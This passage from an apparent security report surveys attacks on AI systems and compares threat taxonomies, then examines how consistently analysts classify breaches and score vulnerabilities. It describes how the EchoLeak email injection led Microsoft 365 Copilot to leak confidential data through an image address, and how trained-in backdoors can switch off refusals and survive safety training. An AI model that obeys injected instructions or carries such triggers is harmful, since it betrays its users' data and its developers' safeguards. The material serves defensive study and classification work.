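| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Control of an input, plus knowledge of the model or many attempts | A wrong answer, such as "harmless" for a malicious program |
| Data poisoning | Control of some of the training data | A model that performs badly, either generally or on chosen subjects |
| Trained-in backdoor | Control of training data or of the model, and usually a way to submit the trigger later | Chosen behaviour on demand |
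| Direct prompt injection | Access as a user | Answers the operator forbids, or the operator's hidden instructions |
| Indirect prompt injection | Control of something the model will read | Use of the victim's access |
| Prompt that leads to code execution | Influence over a prompt, and an application that runs the model's output | The ability to run programs on the application's computer |
| Model extraction or distillation | Many queries | Some of the weights, or an imitation of the model |
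| Misuse of an agent's tools | Influence over the agent or over its list of tools | Whatever the tools can do |

#### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered images that made self-driving cars swerve into the oncoming lane and made classifiers label stop signs as speed limit signs.

An attacker's changes to an image can be too small for a person to notice, because a model adds up evidence from the whole image. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 100,000 pixel values by a weight, adds the results and answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero. The weights have an average size of 0.01. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10. That could easily change the answer, although no single pixel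 looks different. Real models are more complicated, but small changes can add up in them too.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which way to shift each pixel of an image to cause an error. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little about the model and has to send it inputs and observe its answers. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the access that ordinary users have.

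Evasion can also be a step in an ordinary intrusion. Many security products use AI to recognise malicious programs, and researchers have evaded classifiers that detect malicious files and network intrusions.

#### Data poisoning and trained-in backdoors

Poisoning takes place while a model is learning. Researchers described such attacks in 2006 on a system that learned to recognise computer worms, and in 2008 on a spam filter.

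Large language models are exposed to data poisoning because their developers collect text from all over the internet. Some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a lapsed domain on the list and replace its pages. The publisher can include a hash of each page so that the developer can discard any page that no longer matches. This catches pages that changed after the publisher made the list, but not pages that were malicious from the start. The amount of data also limits how much filtering can help. Vassilev and colleagues cite a recommendation of 11 trillion tokens for training one very large model. If one token in a million were poisoned, the training data would contain 11 million poisoned tokens.

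A trained-in backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the attacker adds examples that teach the model to respond in a chosen way to a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. A trigger could switch off a chatbot's refusals or make a programming assistant suggest insecure code. The attacker can also publish a model that already contains the backdoor, and researchers have found that some backdoors survive further training by the people who adopt the model, including safety training.

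Close examination of the released files could reveal the xz backdoor, but a model's weights are a long list of numbers that nobody can yet interpret reliably enough to rule out a trigger. A signature on the file identifies the publisher, not what the model learned. "Backdoor" also has a slightly different meaning for models, since the trigger gives the attacker control over the model's behaviour but not necessarily access to the computer that runs it.

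#### Prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a company might instruct its chatbot to discuss only its products, and a user might type something that makes the chatbot ignore that instruction. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer has tried to prevent. The attacker often gains little beyond the answer, though the answer may reveal the operator's instructions or help with something dangerous.

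Indirect prompt injection is usually more serious for the user, because the attacker uses the user's access. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a well-documented case, EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. The researchers showed that an outsider could send the employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email along with genuine documents and follow the instructions, which directed it to put confidential information into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would then try to load the image, sending the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers and said that it had affected no customers.

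Vassilev and colleagues compare the underlying flaw to the one behind SQL injection, because in both cases instructions and data arrive through the same channel. The repairs differ, however. A programmer can send a database the instruction and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as an instruction. A language model reads its operator's instructions, the user's question and the attacker's email as one sequence of tokens. Developers can train it to give the email less weight, but they can't guarantee that it will.

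#### Code execution and tools

Some applications run code that a model writes. For example, an assistant that draws charts may write a short program and execute it immediately. An attacker who can influence the prompt, through direct or indirect injection, may be able to choose the program. The attack then becomes an ordinary intrusion, and the attacker could go on to steal credentials or look for other machines. RAND's 2024 list of ways to steal model weights includes such prompts for this reason.

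Most of the fix belongs in the application. If the program runs in an isolated environment without credentials or a network connection, the worst result is probably a bad chart.

An agent's tools give an attacker similar opportunities without any new code, as in the earlier example of an agent that sends out a file. The attacker can also tamper with the tools. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who registers a malicious tool under the same name as a genuine database tool but with a higher priority. Agents that look up the tool by name will then send their queries to the attacker.

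#### Extraction and distillation

Model extraction uses a model's answers to calculate something about its weights or structure. A language model's last step turns an internal list of numbers, *h*, into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = *W* × *h*

*W* is the model's final layer. Suppose *h* has 1,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Each answer then comes with 50,000 scores, but every set of scores is a mixture of the same 1,000 patterns. An attacker who collects somewhat more than 1,000 complete sets will find no new patterns in the extra ones, and can infer the size of *h* from this. The attacker can also use the patterns to recover *W*, apart from a choice of coordinates that doesn't affect the answers.

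Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* to recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. A single layer is far from a working copy of a model. Providers can make the attack harder by returning only text or a few scores, so Vassilev and colleagues treat the amount of detail in a model's answers as part of an attacker's access.

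In distillation, the attacker trains another model on the target model's answers. The new model imitates the original's behaviour without containing its weights, which may be good enough for many purposes. Distillation is difficult to stop because each query can look innocent. The attacker may be a paying customer with a valid password, so login checks don't block them. The provider has to notice a suspicious pattern across thousands of queries, possibly from many accounts.

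### EchoLeak in five classifications

The main AI classifications start from different things, so EchoLeak ends up in quite different places.

| Scheme | One entry describes | Arranged by | Where EchoLeak goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2025 | An attack on a model | The attacker's goal, then the access it takes | Indirect Prompt Injection, under privacy compromises |
| ATLAS | Something attackers do | The attacker's goal at each step | LLM Prompt Injection (indirect), then separate techniques for collecting and removing the data |
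| OWASP, language models | A major risk | A list of ten | Prompt injection, and arguably two others |
| OWASP, agents | A major risk | A list of ten | Agent goal hijacking, if Copilot counts as an agent |
| Cisco | An attack or a harmful output | The attacker's objective | Indirect Prompt Injection, under Goal Hijacking |
| RAND, 2026 | A type of weakness | The part of the AI system that has it | The retrieval system and the boundary between instructions and data |

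#### NIST's taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive AI, which sorts or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They then classify an attack by when it takes place, what the attacker wants, what the attacker can control and how much the attacker knows. An attacker may want to make either kind of system unavailable, make it behave wrongly or learn something private. With generative AI, the attacker may also want to get round restrictions on its use.

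An analyst would record EchoLeak as an attack on a deployed generative system by someone who wanted private information and controlled a resource the model would read. This record identifies what a defender could take away from the attacker. But the same method can serve several goals. The identifier for indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015, appears under three, so anyone counting attacks needs to record the goal as well as the identifier.

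In November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft successor to the 2025 taxonomy, which is open for comment until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them. It uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the 2025 edition used "AI", which makes it harder to find by searching for the old term.

#### ATLAS

ATLAS has the same structure as ATT&CK, with tactics and techniques, and adds case studies. It covers both attacks through a model and ordinary methods such as stealing session cookies, so an analyst can use it to describe an attack that moves between the model and the computers around it.

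It has grown quickly:

| Source and date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE, September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| Vectra AI, for November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| EC-Council, undated | 16 | 170 | Not given separately | 57 |

The November figures come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and the highest totals come from EC-Council, a company that trains security staff. EC-Council's count of 170 techniques probably includes sub-techniques, because the two November figures add up to 140. ATLAS has since moved to monthly releases (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*), so any total soon goes out of date.

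Since September 2025, ATLAS has also recorded the evidence behind each technique. MITRE uses three levels:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in research.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a test on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Users can now filter the catalogue by these levels. This improves on ATT&CK, where readers often assume that every entry describes something attackers have done. EchoLeak by itself would support "demonstrated", since researchers found it and Microsoft reported no victims. But the label applies to the technique as a whole, and a single real attack is enough for "realized". The filter therefore shows a company which techniques have been used in real attacks, but not how common they are.

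#### OWASP's two lists

Besides its ranking of web risks, OWASP has separate top-ten lists for language models and for agents. According to Chang and colleagues, the list for language models includes prompt injection, insecure output handling and sensitive information disclosure. The first is a method, the second a flaw and the third a result, a mixture that also caused problems in the 1994 firewall textbook. EchoLeak fits all three categories because the attacker injected a prompt, the application displayed an unsafe image address, and confidential information leaked.

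This overlap between entries matters little for the lists' purpose, which is to remind developers of what can go wrong. A developer who reads all three entries that apply to EchoLeak has three chances to prevent it. But anyone using the list to count incidents would need a rule for choosing which entry to count each one under.

#### Cisco's framework

Cisco, which makes network and security products, published its framework in December 2025. It has 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques, and it covers harmful content as well as attacks.

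EchoLeak exposes a problem with the top level of Cisco's framework. The framework puts indirect prompt injection under Goal Hijacking, but hijacking Copilot was only a means of getting confidential information, and data theft is listed separately under Data Privacy Violations. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that one technique can serve several objectives, but they still assign each technique to just one. A chart of incidents by objective could therefore show EchoLeak as goal hijacking under Cisco's scheme and as a privacy attack under NIST's, although both schemes are meant to sort attacks by what the attacker wants.

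Of the 112 sub-techniques, 25 are types of harmful content, such as profanity and animal abuse. These are results rather than methods, and some can occur without an attacker. Some labels also differ between the published text and its appendix. AITech-1.3 is "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection" in one and "Goal Manipulation" in the other, so it is safer to cite both the number and the name.

Chang and colleagues compare their framework with its rivals on seven points and give it full marks on all seven. Some of their ratings of the rivals are harsh. They say that ATLAS does not cover agents and their tools, but three months earlier MITRE had added 15 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS, nearly all of them about agents or the data they use. The complaint may still be partly right, because Arpashree, in *MITRE ATLAS for Agentic AI*, finds a gap in ATLAS's coverage of the Model Context Protocol,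 a common way to connect models to tools. Cisco lists 14 types of threat for this protocol.

#### RAND's 31 classes

*A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) starts from the system instead of the attack. It examines what could be wrong with each part of a generative AI system, from the training data to the user interface. It identifies 31 classes of vulnerability, which are weaknesses in CWE's terms.

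This approach would classify EchoLeak by where the system let an outsider's email act as an instruction. Alhajjar and colleagues name the context window (the text a model can consider at once), the retrieval system and the boundaries of the prompt as major points of exposure, and EchoLeak involved all three. The classification would show the system's builders which parts they need to change, though it would not record what the attacker stole.

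*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) combines the two approaches by marking 11 types of attack on a diagram of an AI system. Builders can use the diagram to see which attacks reach which part, but it is still based on attacks that someone has already thought of.

### Does AI need separate taxonomies?

Alhajjar and colleagues give the best reason for having separate classes for attacks on AI. They find that most of their 31 classes differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws because they come from the way a model learns, not from a coding mistake. Many can therefore be only partly patched. In the case of EchoLeak, Microsoft could close the route that the researchers had found, but Copilot still had to read emails from strangers, and a differently worded email might work by another route. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on an extension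 of Gödel's logic, that supports monitoring and updating AI systems continuously.

Testing also has to change, because a model may refuse a prompt many times and then comply, whereas an ordinary exploit against a given program often either works every time or fails every time. Suppose a malicious prompt has a 2% chance of working on each attempt. A tester who tries it once has a 98% chance of missing the problem, but an attacker who tries it 100 times has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Alhajjar and colleagues therefore recommend repeating tests many times.

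But a list of possible weaknesses doesn't show how attackers get in. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on AI systems left exposed to the internet. The attackers exploited LiteLLM gateways, collected credentials, set up ways to keep their access and used the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. ATT&CK already had techniques for all of these actions. The compromised LiteLLM packages described earlier also spread by ordinary means.

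Ordinary flaws in AI software are plentiful too. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues count 2,130 AI-related entries in the CVE register for 2025, 34.6% more than in 2024. They also found many AI servers open to the internet and running outdated software. Their employer, Trend Micro, sells protection against such attacks, and their count of flaws doesn't measure how many attacks occurred. Still, a company would have its priorities wrong if it hired specialists in prompt injection but left its model server unpatched.

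Separate lists also give the same attack different names. NIST calls the kind of attack used on Copilot "indirect prompt injection", Cisco calls it "goal hijacking" at the top level of its framework, and OWASP might call it "agent goal hijacking". MITRE now has two entries for it, one in ATLAS and one in ATT&CK. An analyst who searches for one name could easily miss reports filed under another.

The two sides may be closer than they seem. Alhajjar and colleagues want existing global standards to include AI weaknesses, with clear criteria for what to list, and they accept that some weaknesses in conventional computer architecture are just as hard to remove as those in AI. Critics of separate lists have to admit that a general catalogue can be slow to add new attacks. ATT&CK had no technique for the central step of EchoLeak until version 20 came out in October 2026, 16 months after EchoLeak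 was disclosed.

A sensible scheme would use detailed AI classes where they lead to a different defence, as they do for training data and prompts, and the general catalogues for everything else. An incident record should allow both. EchoLeak began with an ordinary email and ended with an ordinary web request, and a defender could have stopped it by blocking either one, without making the model harder to mislead.

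### The taxonomy that classified all 133 incidents

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) covers a much broader range of AI risks. Its nine classes include attacks, such as poisoning, and failures that need no attacker, such as bias and invented facts. Huwyler tested the classes on 133 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found a class for every case. He presents this "100% classification coverage" as empirical validation.

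Huwyler is the only named author, and he doesn't say who classified the incidents or whether anyone else checked the results. If he classified them himself, the person who best knew what each class was meant to cover also decided whether the incidents fitted. He had also used the same database to choose which specific threats to emphasise within the classes, so classifying its incidents was not an independent test.

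His account of the results is inconsistent as well:

| | In the methods | In the results |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the incidents | 2019 to 2025 | 30 May to 17 November 2025 |
| Most common classes | Unreliable outputs and biases | Misuse, then unreliable outputs |

The results include 81 cases of misuse, 36 of unreliable outputs and seven involving the supply chain. These add up to 124, which leaves nine cases with no stated class. They may belong to the classes he does not count individually, but his figures are not enough to confirm this.

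Even a flawless count would show only that the classes are exhaustive for these cases, which is one of the easiest criteria to meet. Two classes, "somebody misused an AI system" and "an AI system failed by itself", would probably have covered nearly all 133 incidents too. Huwyler's misuse class is almost as broad. It covers any unintended, unethical or malicious use and accounts for 61% of the cases.

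A classification with full coverage can also have overlapping classes, and several of Huwyler's overlap. A "tainted open-source model" belongs under poisoning and a "compromised pre-trained model" under supply chain, but a single backdoored model could easily be both. Extraction appears under adversarial attacks and again under threats to intellectual property. An analyst could assign every such case to a class and still have no good reason to choose that class over another.

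A more convincing test would fix the definitions in advance, have several people classify incidents that the author had not used, and report how often they chose the same class. It would also measure whether knowing the class helps anyone decide what to do. Huwyler's misuse class gives little help with that decision because it combines prompt injection with deepfakes. In a prompt injection, the AI system is the target, and limiting what it can access may help. In a deepfake fraud, the criminal uses AI against a person, who would do better to hang up and call back on a known number. A company that learned only that 81 of 133 incidents were "misuse" would not know which of these to prepare for.

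## Do people classify the same attack alike, and can the counts be trusted?

Huwyler's percentages depended heavily on how one author drew his classes. Much better statistics have a milder form of the same problem. In 2026 Verizon ranked the first steps in about 20,000 breaches, leaving out those that involved error or misuse:

| First step | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 20% | 31% |
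| Phishing | 16% | 16% |
| Credential abuse | 22% | 13% |
| Pretexting | No separate class | 6% |

A change in the classification rules explains part of the fall in credential abuse, and so part of attackers' apparent switch from passwords to exploits within a year. Pretexting had no class of its own in the earlier ranking, so a breach in which an attacker tricked someone into revealing a password and then logged in could count as credential abuse. Verizon calculates that credential abuse would have been 16% without the new class, so the change accounts for three of the nine percentage points by which it fell.

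The invented help-desk incident would probably have counted as credential abuse under the old rule, because the login was the first step that had a class. It counts as pretexting under the new rule, although the caller did the same things.

Verizon had a good reason for the change. A phishing victim responds to a message some time after it was sent, while a pretexting attacker is usually talking to the victim at the time. Staff can learn to check who sent an email, but it is harder to train a help desk to refuse attackers while still helping everyone else. The new class makes the ranking more useful, though harder to compare with last year's.

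If the breaches were a random sample, the margin of error on the 13% would be about half a percentage point, but the new class changed the figure by six times that much.

The sample also changed, because Verizon gained contributors and collected more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. One campaign can shift the ranking. In an invented example, 2,000 of 10,000 breaches, or 20%, began with an exploit. Adding 1,600 victims of a single campaign like the MOVEit thefts would raise the share to 3,600 of 11,600, or 31%, even if nothing changed for anyone else. The real increase may well have several causes. The share also depends on the mix of industries, since in Verizon's figures 38% of breaches in manufacturing began with an exploit, but only 20% in healthcare.

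### Can the shares be added?

The ranking uses the first action that Verizon could determine in each breach. Counting credential abuse at any point in a breach raises its share from 13% to 39% and returns it to first place. Both figures are correct. The 13% is more useful for deciding how to keep intruders out, and the 39% for deciding how much to spend on protecting logins throughout the network, since an intruder who got in with an exploit often uses someone's password to go further.

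Phishing, pretexting and credential abuse add up to 35%, more than the 31% for exploitation. That sum is valid only if no breach is counted in more than one of the three classes, and Verizon notes that both phishing and pretexting overlap with credential abuse. However, the effect of the new rule suggests that Verizon counts each breach once. If it had counted overlapping breaches in both classes, credential abuse would have stayed at 16% when pretexting was added.

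Verizon's summary gives phishing and pretexting as shares of "all breaches", but the ranking leaves out error and misuse. If the two percentages refer to all 22,000 or so breaches, they correspond to about 18% and 7% of the 20,000 in the ranking, which brings the total for phishing, pretexting and stolen credentials to about 38%. Whichever total the percentages refer to, exploitation is the most common single class, but more breaches probably began with one of those other three, so combining them into one class would have changed Verizon's headline.

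### A second set of breaches

*M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident response business Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Its ranking covers the cases in which investigators could tell how the attacker got in. The last column below gives the likely equivalent in Verizon's ranking.

| Mandiant's class | Share | Likely place in Verizon's ranking |
|---|---|---|
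| Exploits | 32% | Exploitation (31%) |
| Voice phishing | 11% | Pretexting (6%) |
| Prior compromise | 10% | Whatever the earlier intruder did, if known |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | Credential abuse (13%) |
| Web compromise | 8% | None of the four classes above |
| Email phishing | 6% | Phishing (16%) |
| Insider threat | 6% | Mostly left out, as misuse |
| Third-party compromise | 5% | Depends on the method |
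| Other | 13% | Various |

The figures for exploits are almost identical, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Mandiant counts an exploit only if the vulnerability has a CVE number and lists SQL injection among its other vectors. The two rankings also differ for earlier years. Exploits have led Mandiant's for six years in a row but have only just taken the lead in Verizon's, so a company that read only Verizon's would think that something had changed in 2025.

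Prior compromise means that one group of attackers took over access from another. Suppose a criminal phishes an employee and passes the access to a ransomware gang. Mandiant would record the gang's intrusion as prior compromise, but an analyst who treated both groups' actions as one breach would record phishing. According to Kutscher's (2026) summary of the full *M-Trends 2026* report, the median time before such a handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. At that speed, it is hard to say whether there were two intrusions or one.

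Mandiant's class for stolen credentials partly reflects missing evidence. It typically covers cases in which the first sign of trouble is an attacker logging in with valid credentials. Mandiant would presumably classify the invented incident as voice phishing if the company had recorded the call to its help desk, but could classify it as stolen credentials without the recording. Old intrusions are especially likely to lack such evidence, because companies commonly keep their logs for 90 days, and Kutscher describes attackers who stayed in networks for nearly 400.

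Like Verizon, Mandiant changed its classes, in its case to separate live conversation from messages such as email. Email phishing fell from 14% of Mandiant's cases in 2024 to 6% in 2025, but some of that drop may be due to relabelling.

The two organisations also see different victims. Mandiant investigates for organisations that call in specialists, while Verizon combines records from many kinds of contributor. Even within Mandiant's cases, the ranking of methods depends on the type of system. According to SecurityWeek, voice phishing was the most common method in Mandiant's cloud cases, at 23%, while exploits accounted for only 6%. For a company that keeps nearly everything in cloud services, those figures are probably more useful than either overall ranking.

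In Mandiant's data, voice phishing, email phishing and stolen credentials add up to 26%, less than the 32% for exploits, whereas the similar group in Verizon's data was ahead of exploits. Mandiant's order would reverse if more than 60% of the prior compromises had begun with deception or a stolen credential. Exploits are the largest single class in both datasets, but it is still unclear whether more attackers get in through software flaws than through deception and stolen credentials.

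Counting attempts gives yet another ranking. Verizon and Anthropic studied what 793 malicious users asked Anthropic's AI models to help with. Of the requests about initial access, 44% involved phishing and 32% exploitation. Many of those attempts may have failed, so this ranking shows what attackers were working on rather than how they got in.

### Measuring agreement

These comparisons don't show whether two analysts would give the same breach the same label. Testing that requires several people to classify the same cases independently.

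The percentage of cases on which they agree is a poor measure by itself, because some agreement is luck. If two analysts each call 90% of incidents "hacking" without reading them, they will agree about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

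Suppose two analysts classify 100 breaches and agree on 70. They used the classes like this:

| Class | First analyst | Second analyst | Chance that both choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 60 | 50 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| Credential abuse | 20 | 30 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| Phishing | 20 | 20 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |

Chance agreement is the sum of the last column, 0.40. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40), or 0.5, so the analysts achieved half of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

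Kappa doesn't measure accuracy. Two analysts who share the same misunderstanding can score 1.

### Three products that label the same threats differently

Many companies use security products that search a computer's activity for signs of an attack. Each search is called a detection rule, and the vendor's analysts usually label it by hand with one or more ATT&CK techniques. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues compared the labels in three commercial products (Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic), using rules collected in October 2022. They looked for specific threats, such as a malicious program, vulnerability or criminal group, that appeared by name in the rules of at least two products.

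| | Threats named by at least two products | Threats named by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 37 | 9 |
| Technique labels | 296 | 141 |
| Labels on which the products agreed | 37 (12.5%) | 4 (2.8%) |

For 19 of the 37 threats, no two products shared a label, and the products agreed completely on only one threat. Virkud and colleagues report overlap rather than kappa, so their figures are not corrected for chance agreement. But chance probably produced little agreement, because there were 191 techniques to choose from.

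These figures overstate the disagreement about labels, because the rules often detect different things. For the criminal group FIN7, one vendor might write a rule for how the group gets in, while another vendor writes one for how it takes data out, and those rules should have different labels. This may partly explain why the three products used 14 techniques for FIN7 and had none in common.

Cases where the rules detect the same behaviour are better evidence. Splunk and Elastic have nearly identical rules for suspicious use of a program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labels this Command and Control, the tactic for communicating with a machine the attacker has taken over, while Splunk labels it Exfiltration, the tactic for removing data. Investigators using the two products would therefore reach different conclusions about what the attacker was doing. Both labels are reasonable,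 since the same lookups can serve either purpose.

In another case, all three products had a rule for a flaw that gives an ordinary Linux user administrator rights. Elastic and Splunk chose Exploitation for Privilege Escalation, while Carbon Black chose Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism. Virkud and colleagues found MITRE's descriptions of the two techniques hard to tell apart and thought both fitted. Carbon Black also labelled its own two rules for a malicious program called NotPetya inconsistently. Anything that triggered the narrower rule would also trigger the broader one, but the broader one had an extra label for credential theft.

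Some of this disagreement would remain even if analysts were more careful. Closely related techniques often rely on the same low-level operations (*A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, 2026), so an analyst who doesn't know what happened before or afterwards may be unable to choose between two techniques.

### CVSS users who disagree with themselves

A CVSS score looks like a measurement, but it comes from eight small classifications. The person scoring a flaw answers eight questions by choosing from a few permitted answers, and a formula turns the answers into a number. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS to score four issues each. The study concentrated on three questions that experienced users had described as difficult:

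- Attack vector: does the attacker reach the flaw over a network, from a neighbouring network, on the machine itself or by touching it?
- User interaction: does somebody other than the attacker have to do something?
- Scope: can the attack affect components beyond the one with the flaw?

Respondents were split almost evenly on some questions. About 60% said the attack vector for a flaw in Adobe Acrobat was local, because the victim opens a document on their own computer. The other 40% chose network, because the document usually arrives by email. For a malicious script stored on a website, 58% said user interaction was required, and many of the others evidently did not count visiting the page as interaction.

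Participants disagreed most about Scope. For each of the five vulnerabilities tested, about 60% gave one answer and 40% the other. With that split, two people picked at random would agree only 52% of the time, barely more often than if they had each tossed a coin.

A majority vote would have produced the officially correct attack vector for Acrobat but the wrong scope for both website flaws in the test.

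Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which, like kappa, allows for chance but treats the answers as points on a scale. The coefficient was 0.21 for the Acrobat attack vector and below 0.1 for every question about scope. For another flaw, it was 0.75 even though about 60% chose network and nearly 30% chose neighbouring network, because those two answers are next to each other on the scale. These values therefore can't be compared with kappa values.

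Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original issues, mixed with two that were new to them. Of these people, 68% changed at least one severity rating, for example from medium to high. Across the four issues that Wunder and colleagues retested, 51 of 118 ratings (43%) changed. The figure for people is higher presumably because each person had two chances to change. Some changes may have been small, since a score of 6.9 is medium and 7.0 is high. Even so, if the same person gives a different rating 43% of the time, agreement between colleagues at one point in time does not make the score reliable.

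The number of years people had used CVSS made no difference to how often they gave the officially correct answers, although an earlier study by Allodi and colleagues had found that experience improved accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of the participants had never read them. The guidance on hard cases was spread across three documents, which may have discouraged people from reading it.

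The study covers CVSS version 3.1. Version 4.0, released in November 2023, addresses two of these problems by dropping the scope metric and separating active from passive user interaction, but the problem with attack vector remains. Similar disagreement over CWE would not be surprising, since MITRE has doubts about how accurately the industry identifies root causes.

### Approval is not agreement

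Approval in a survey, such as Daigle found for Howard's 1997 taxonomy, is evidence of a scheme's reputation, not of whether people apply it consistently. Two people can both agree that the classes are clear while understanding them differently, and they would not discover the difference until they classified the same incident.

Daigle's format could not have shown this. He offered four levels of agreement and no neutral option because he wanted each person to make a definite decision. He also chose people for their background in security. Both choices make sense for collecting expert opinion, but not for testing repeatability.

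The CVSS study collected both opinions and scores from the same people. About 80% of participants called CVSS useful, although 85% considered it inconsistent and their own scores were inconsistent. People can have good reasons to value a scheme that they apply differently. For example, one participant liked the questions in CVSS but disliked the scoring.

Wunder and colleagues got better agreement in their own work by preparing carefully. Two of the researchers had to sort 311 written comments into 21 categories. They agreed on written definitions, tried them on 40 comments, discussed where they differed and revised the definitions before classifying the full set. Kappa was above 0.75 for 11 categories and above 0.4 for another seven. The remaining three were catch-all categories for unclear comments. Few security teams prepare this thoroughly before labelling incidents.

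### MITRE's reply

When Virkud and colleagues showed MITRE their results, a staff member replied that inconsistent labels might not be a problem and that the diversity could even be good. That is defensible if people use the labels to explain alerts, because two investigators who describe the same event differently may each notice something the other missed. Virkud and colleagues accept this for experienced professionals, but object when companies use the labels to score products. The three products had rules for between 48% and 55% of all techniques. If vendors attach different techniques to the same behaviour, a difference of a few points between two products is very weak evidence of which one detects more attacks.

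MITRE's researchers have since worked on a related problem. Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar (2025), in *Ambiguous Techniques*, call a technique ambiguous if the activity a defender can observe is not enough to show whether the intent is malicious. They suggest three kinds of context that can help:

- Peripheral context comes from outside the network, such as a warning that a criminal group is targeting the company's industry.
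- Chain context comes from other techniques that occur before, after or at the same time.
- Technique context covers who did it, what exactly they did, when, and where in the network.

In the invented help-desk incident, a search for servers on the network would look innocent if an engineer ran it on a weekday morning, but much more suspicious if it came from a payroll clerk's account at night, an hour after a password reset.

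Cunningham and Feffer (2026), in *Context to Confidence*, add confidence scores. They rate each source of log data on six points:

| Quality of the source itself | Value for detecting a given technique |
|---|---|
| How rich and precise the data are | How hard it is for an attacker to evade detection |
| How much volume it generates | How many versions of the technique it can reveal |
| How soon the data arrive | How much it adds about intent |

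The scores help a company choose which logs to collect, but they apply to sources of data, not to labels, so they don't settle the question that Virkud and colleagues raised. In the scores, "ambiguous" means that the activity could be harmless or malicious, whereas Elastic and Splunk both assumed that it was malicious and disagreed about its purpose. A company with excellent logs could be certain that it was under attack and still have two defensible labels for the activity.

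Knowing the surrounding events would often help with that problem too. If a large file left the network just after the suspicious address lookups, Exfiltration would be the better label. But vendors assign labels when they write a rule, before anyone knows what those events will be. Virkud and colleagues therefore suggest software that chooses the technique when the alert occurs.

Other work from MITRE deals more directly with how products are scored. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, asks whether a rule labeled with a technique can detect that technique reliably and in every important form. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* examined 144 detection rules for Windows and concluded that the labels alone do not show how deep or how good the coverage is. It proposes measuring how many ways of performing a technique a company can detect, and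 how well it detects them.

#### Labelling by AI models

An AI model could apply the same written definitions to thousands of cases without tiring, which would help with the kind of drift that Wunder and colleagues found over nine months. Cunningham and Feffer already use one to extend their scoring of log sources. They gave it detailed scoring instructions and report that it reproduced their manual analysis, but they give no rate of agreement.

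It would be easier to make a model classify attacks consistently than to show that its classifications are correct. A model trained on rules that vendors labelled will also learn the vendors' disagreements, and testing it against one vendor's labels will count reasonable alternatives as errors. A fair test would have several people label the cases first, then compare the model's agreement with each person to the people's agreement with one another. If two experts agree with a kappa of only 0.5, a model that agrees with one of them at 0.9 has probably learned that expert's habits.

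### Which uses survive imperfect agreement

Totals can be more reliable than individual labels because some errors cancel. Suppose 300 of 1,000 breaches began with pretexting and 700 with credential abuse, and analysts put 20% of each group in the other class. They would label 60 pretexting cases as credential abuse and 140 credential abuse cases as pretexting, so they would report 380 pretexting cases. The pretexting count would be off by 80, although 200 breaches were misclassified.

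The counts can also show the direction of a trend, provided the error rate stays the same. If the true share of pretexting rises from 30% to 40%, these analysts will report a rise from 38% to 44%, which is six points instead of ten. If they also change their definitions between the two years, even the direction may be wrong. Verizon's recalculated 16% is valuable for this reason, and anyone who changes a class should publish at least one year of counts under both the old and new definitions.

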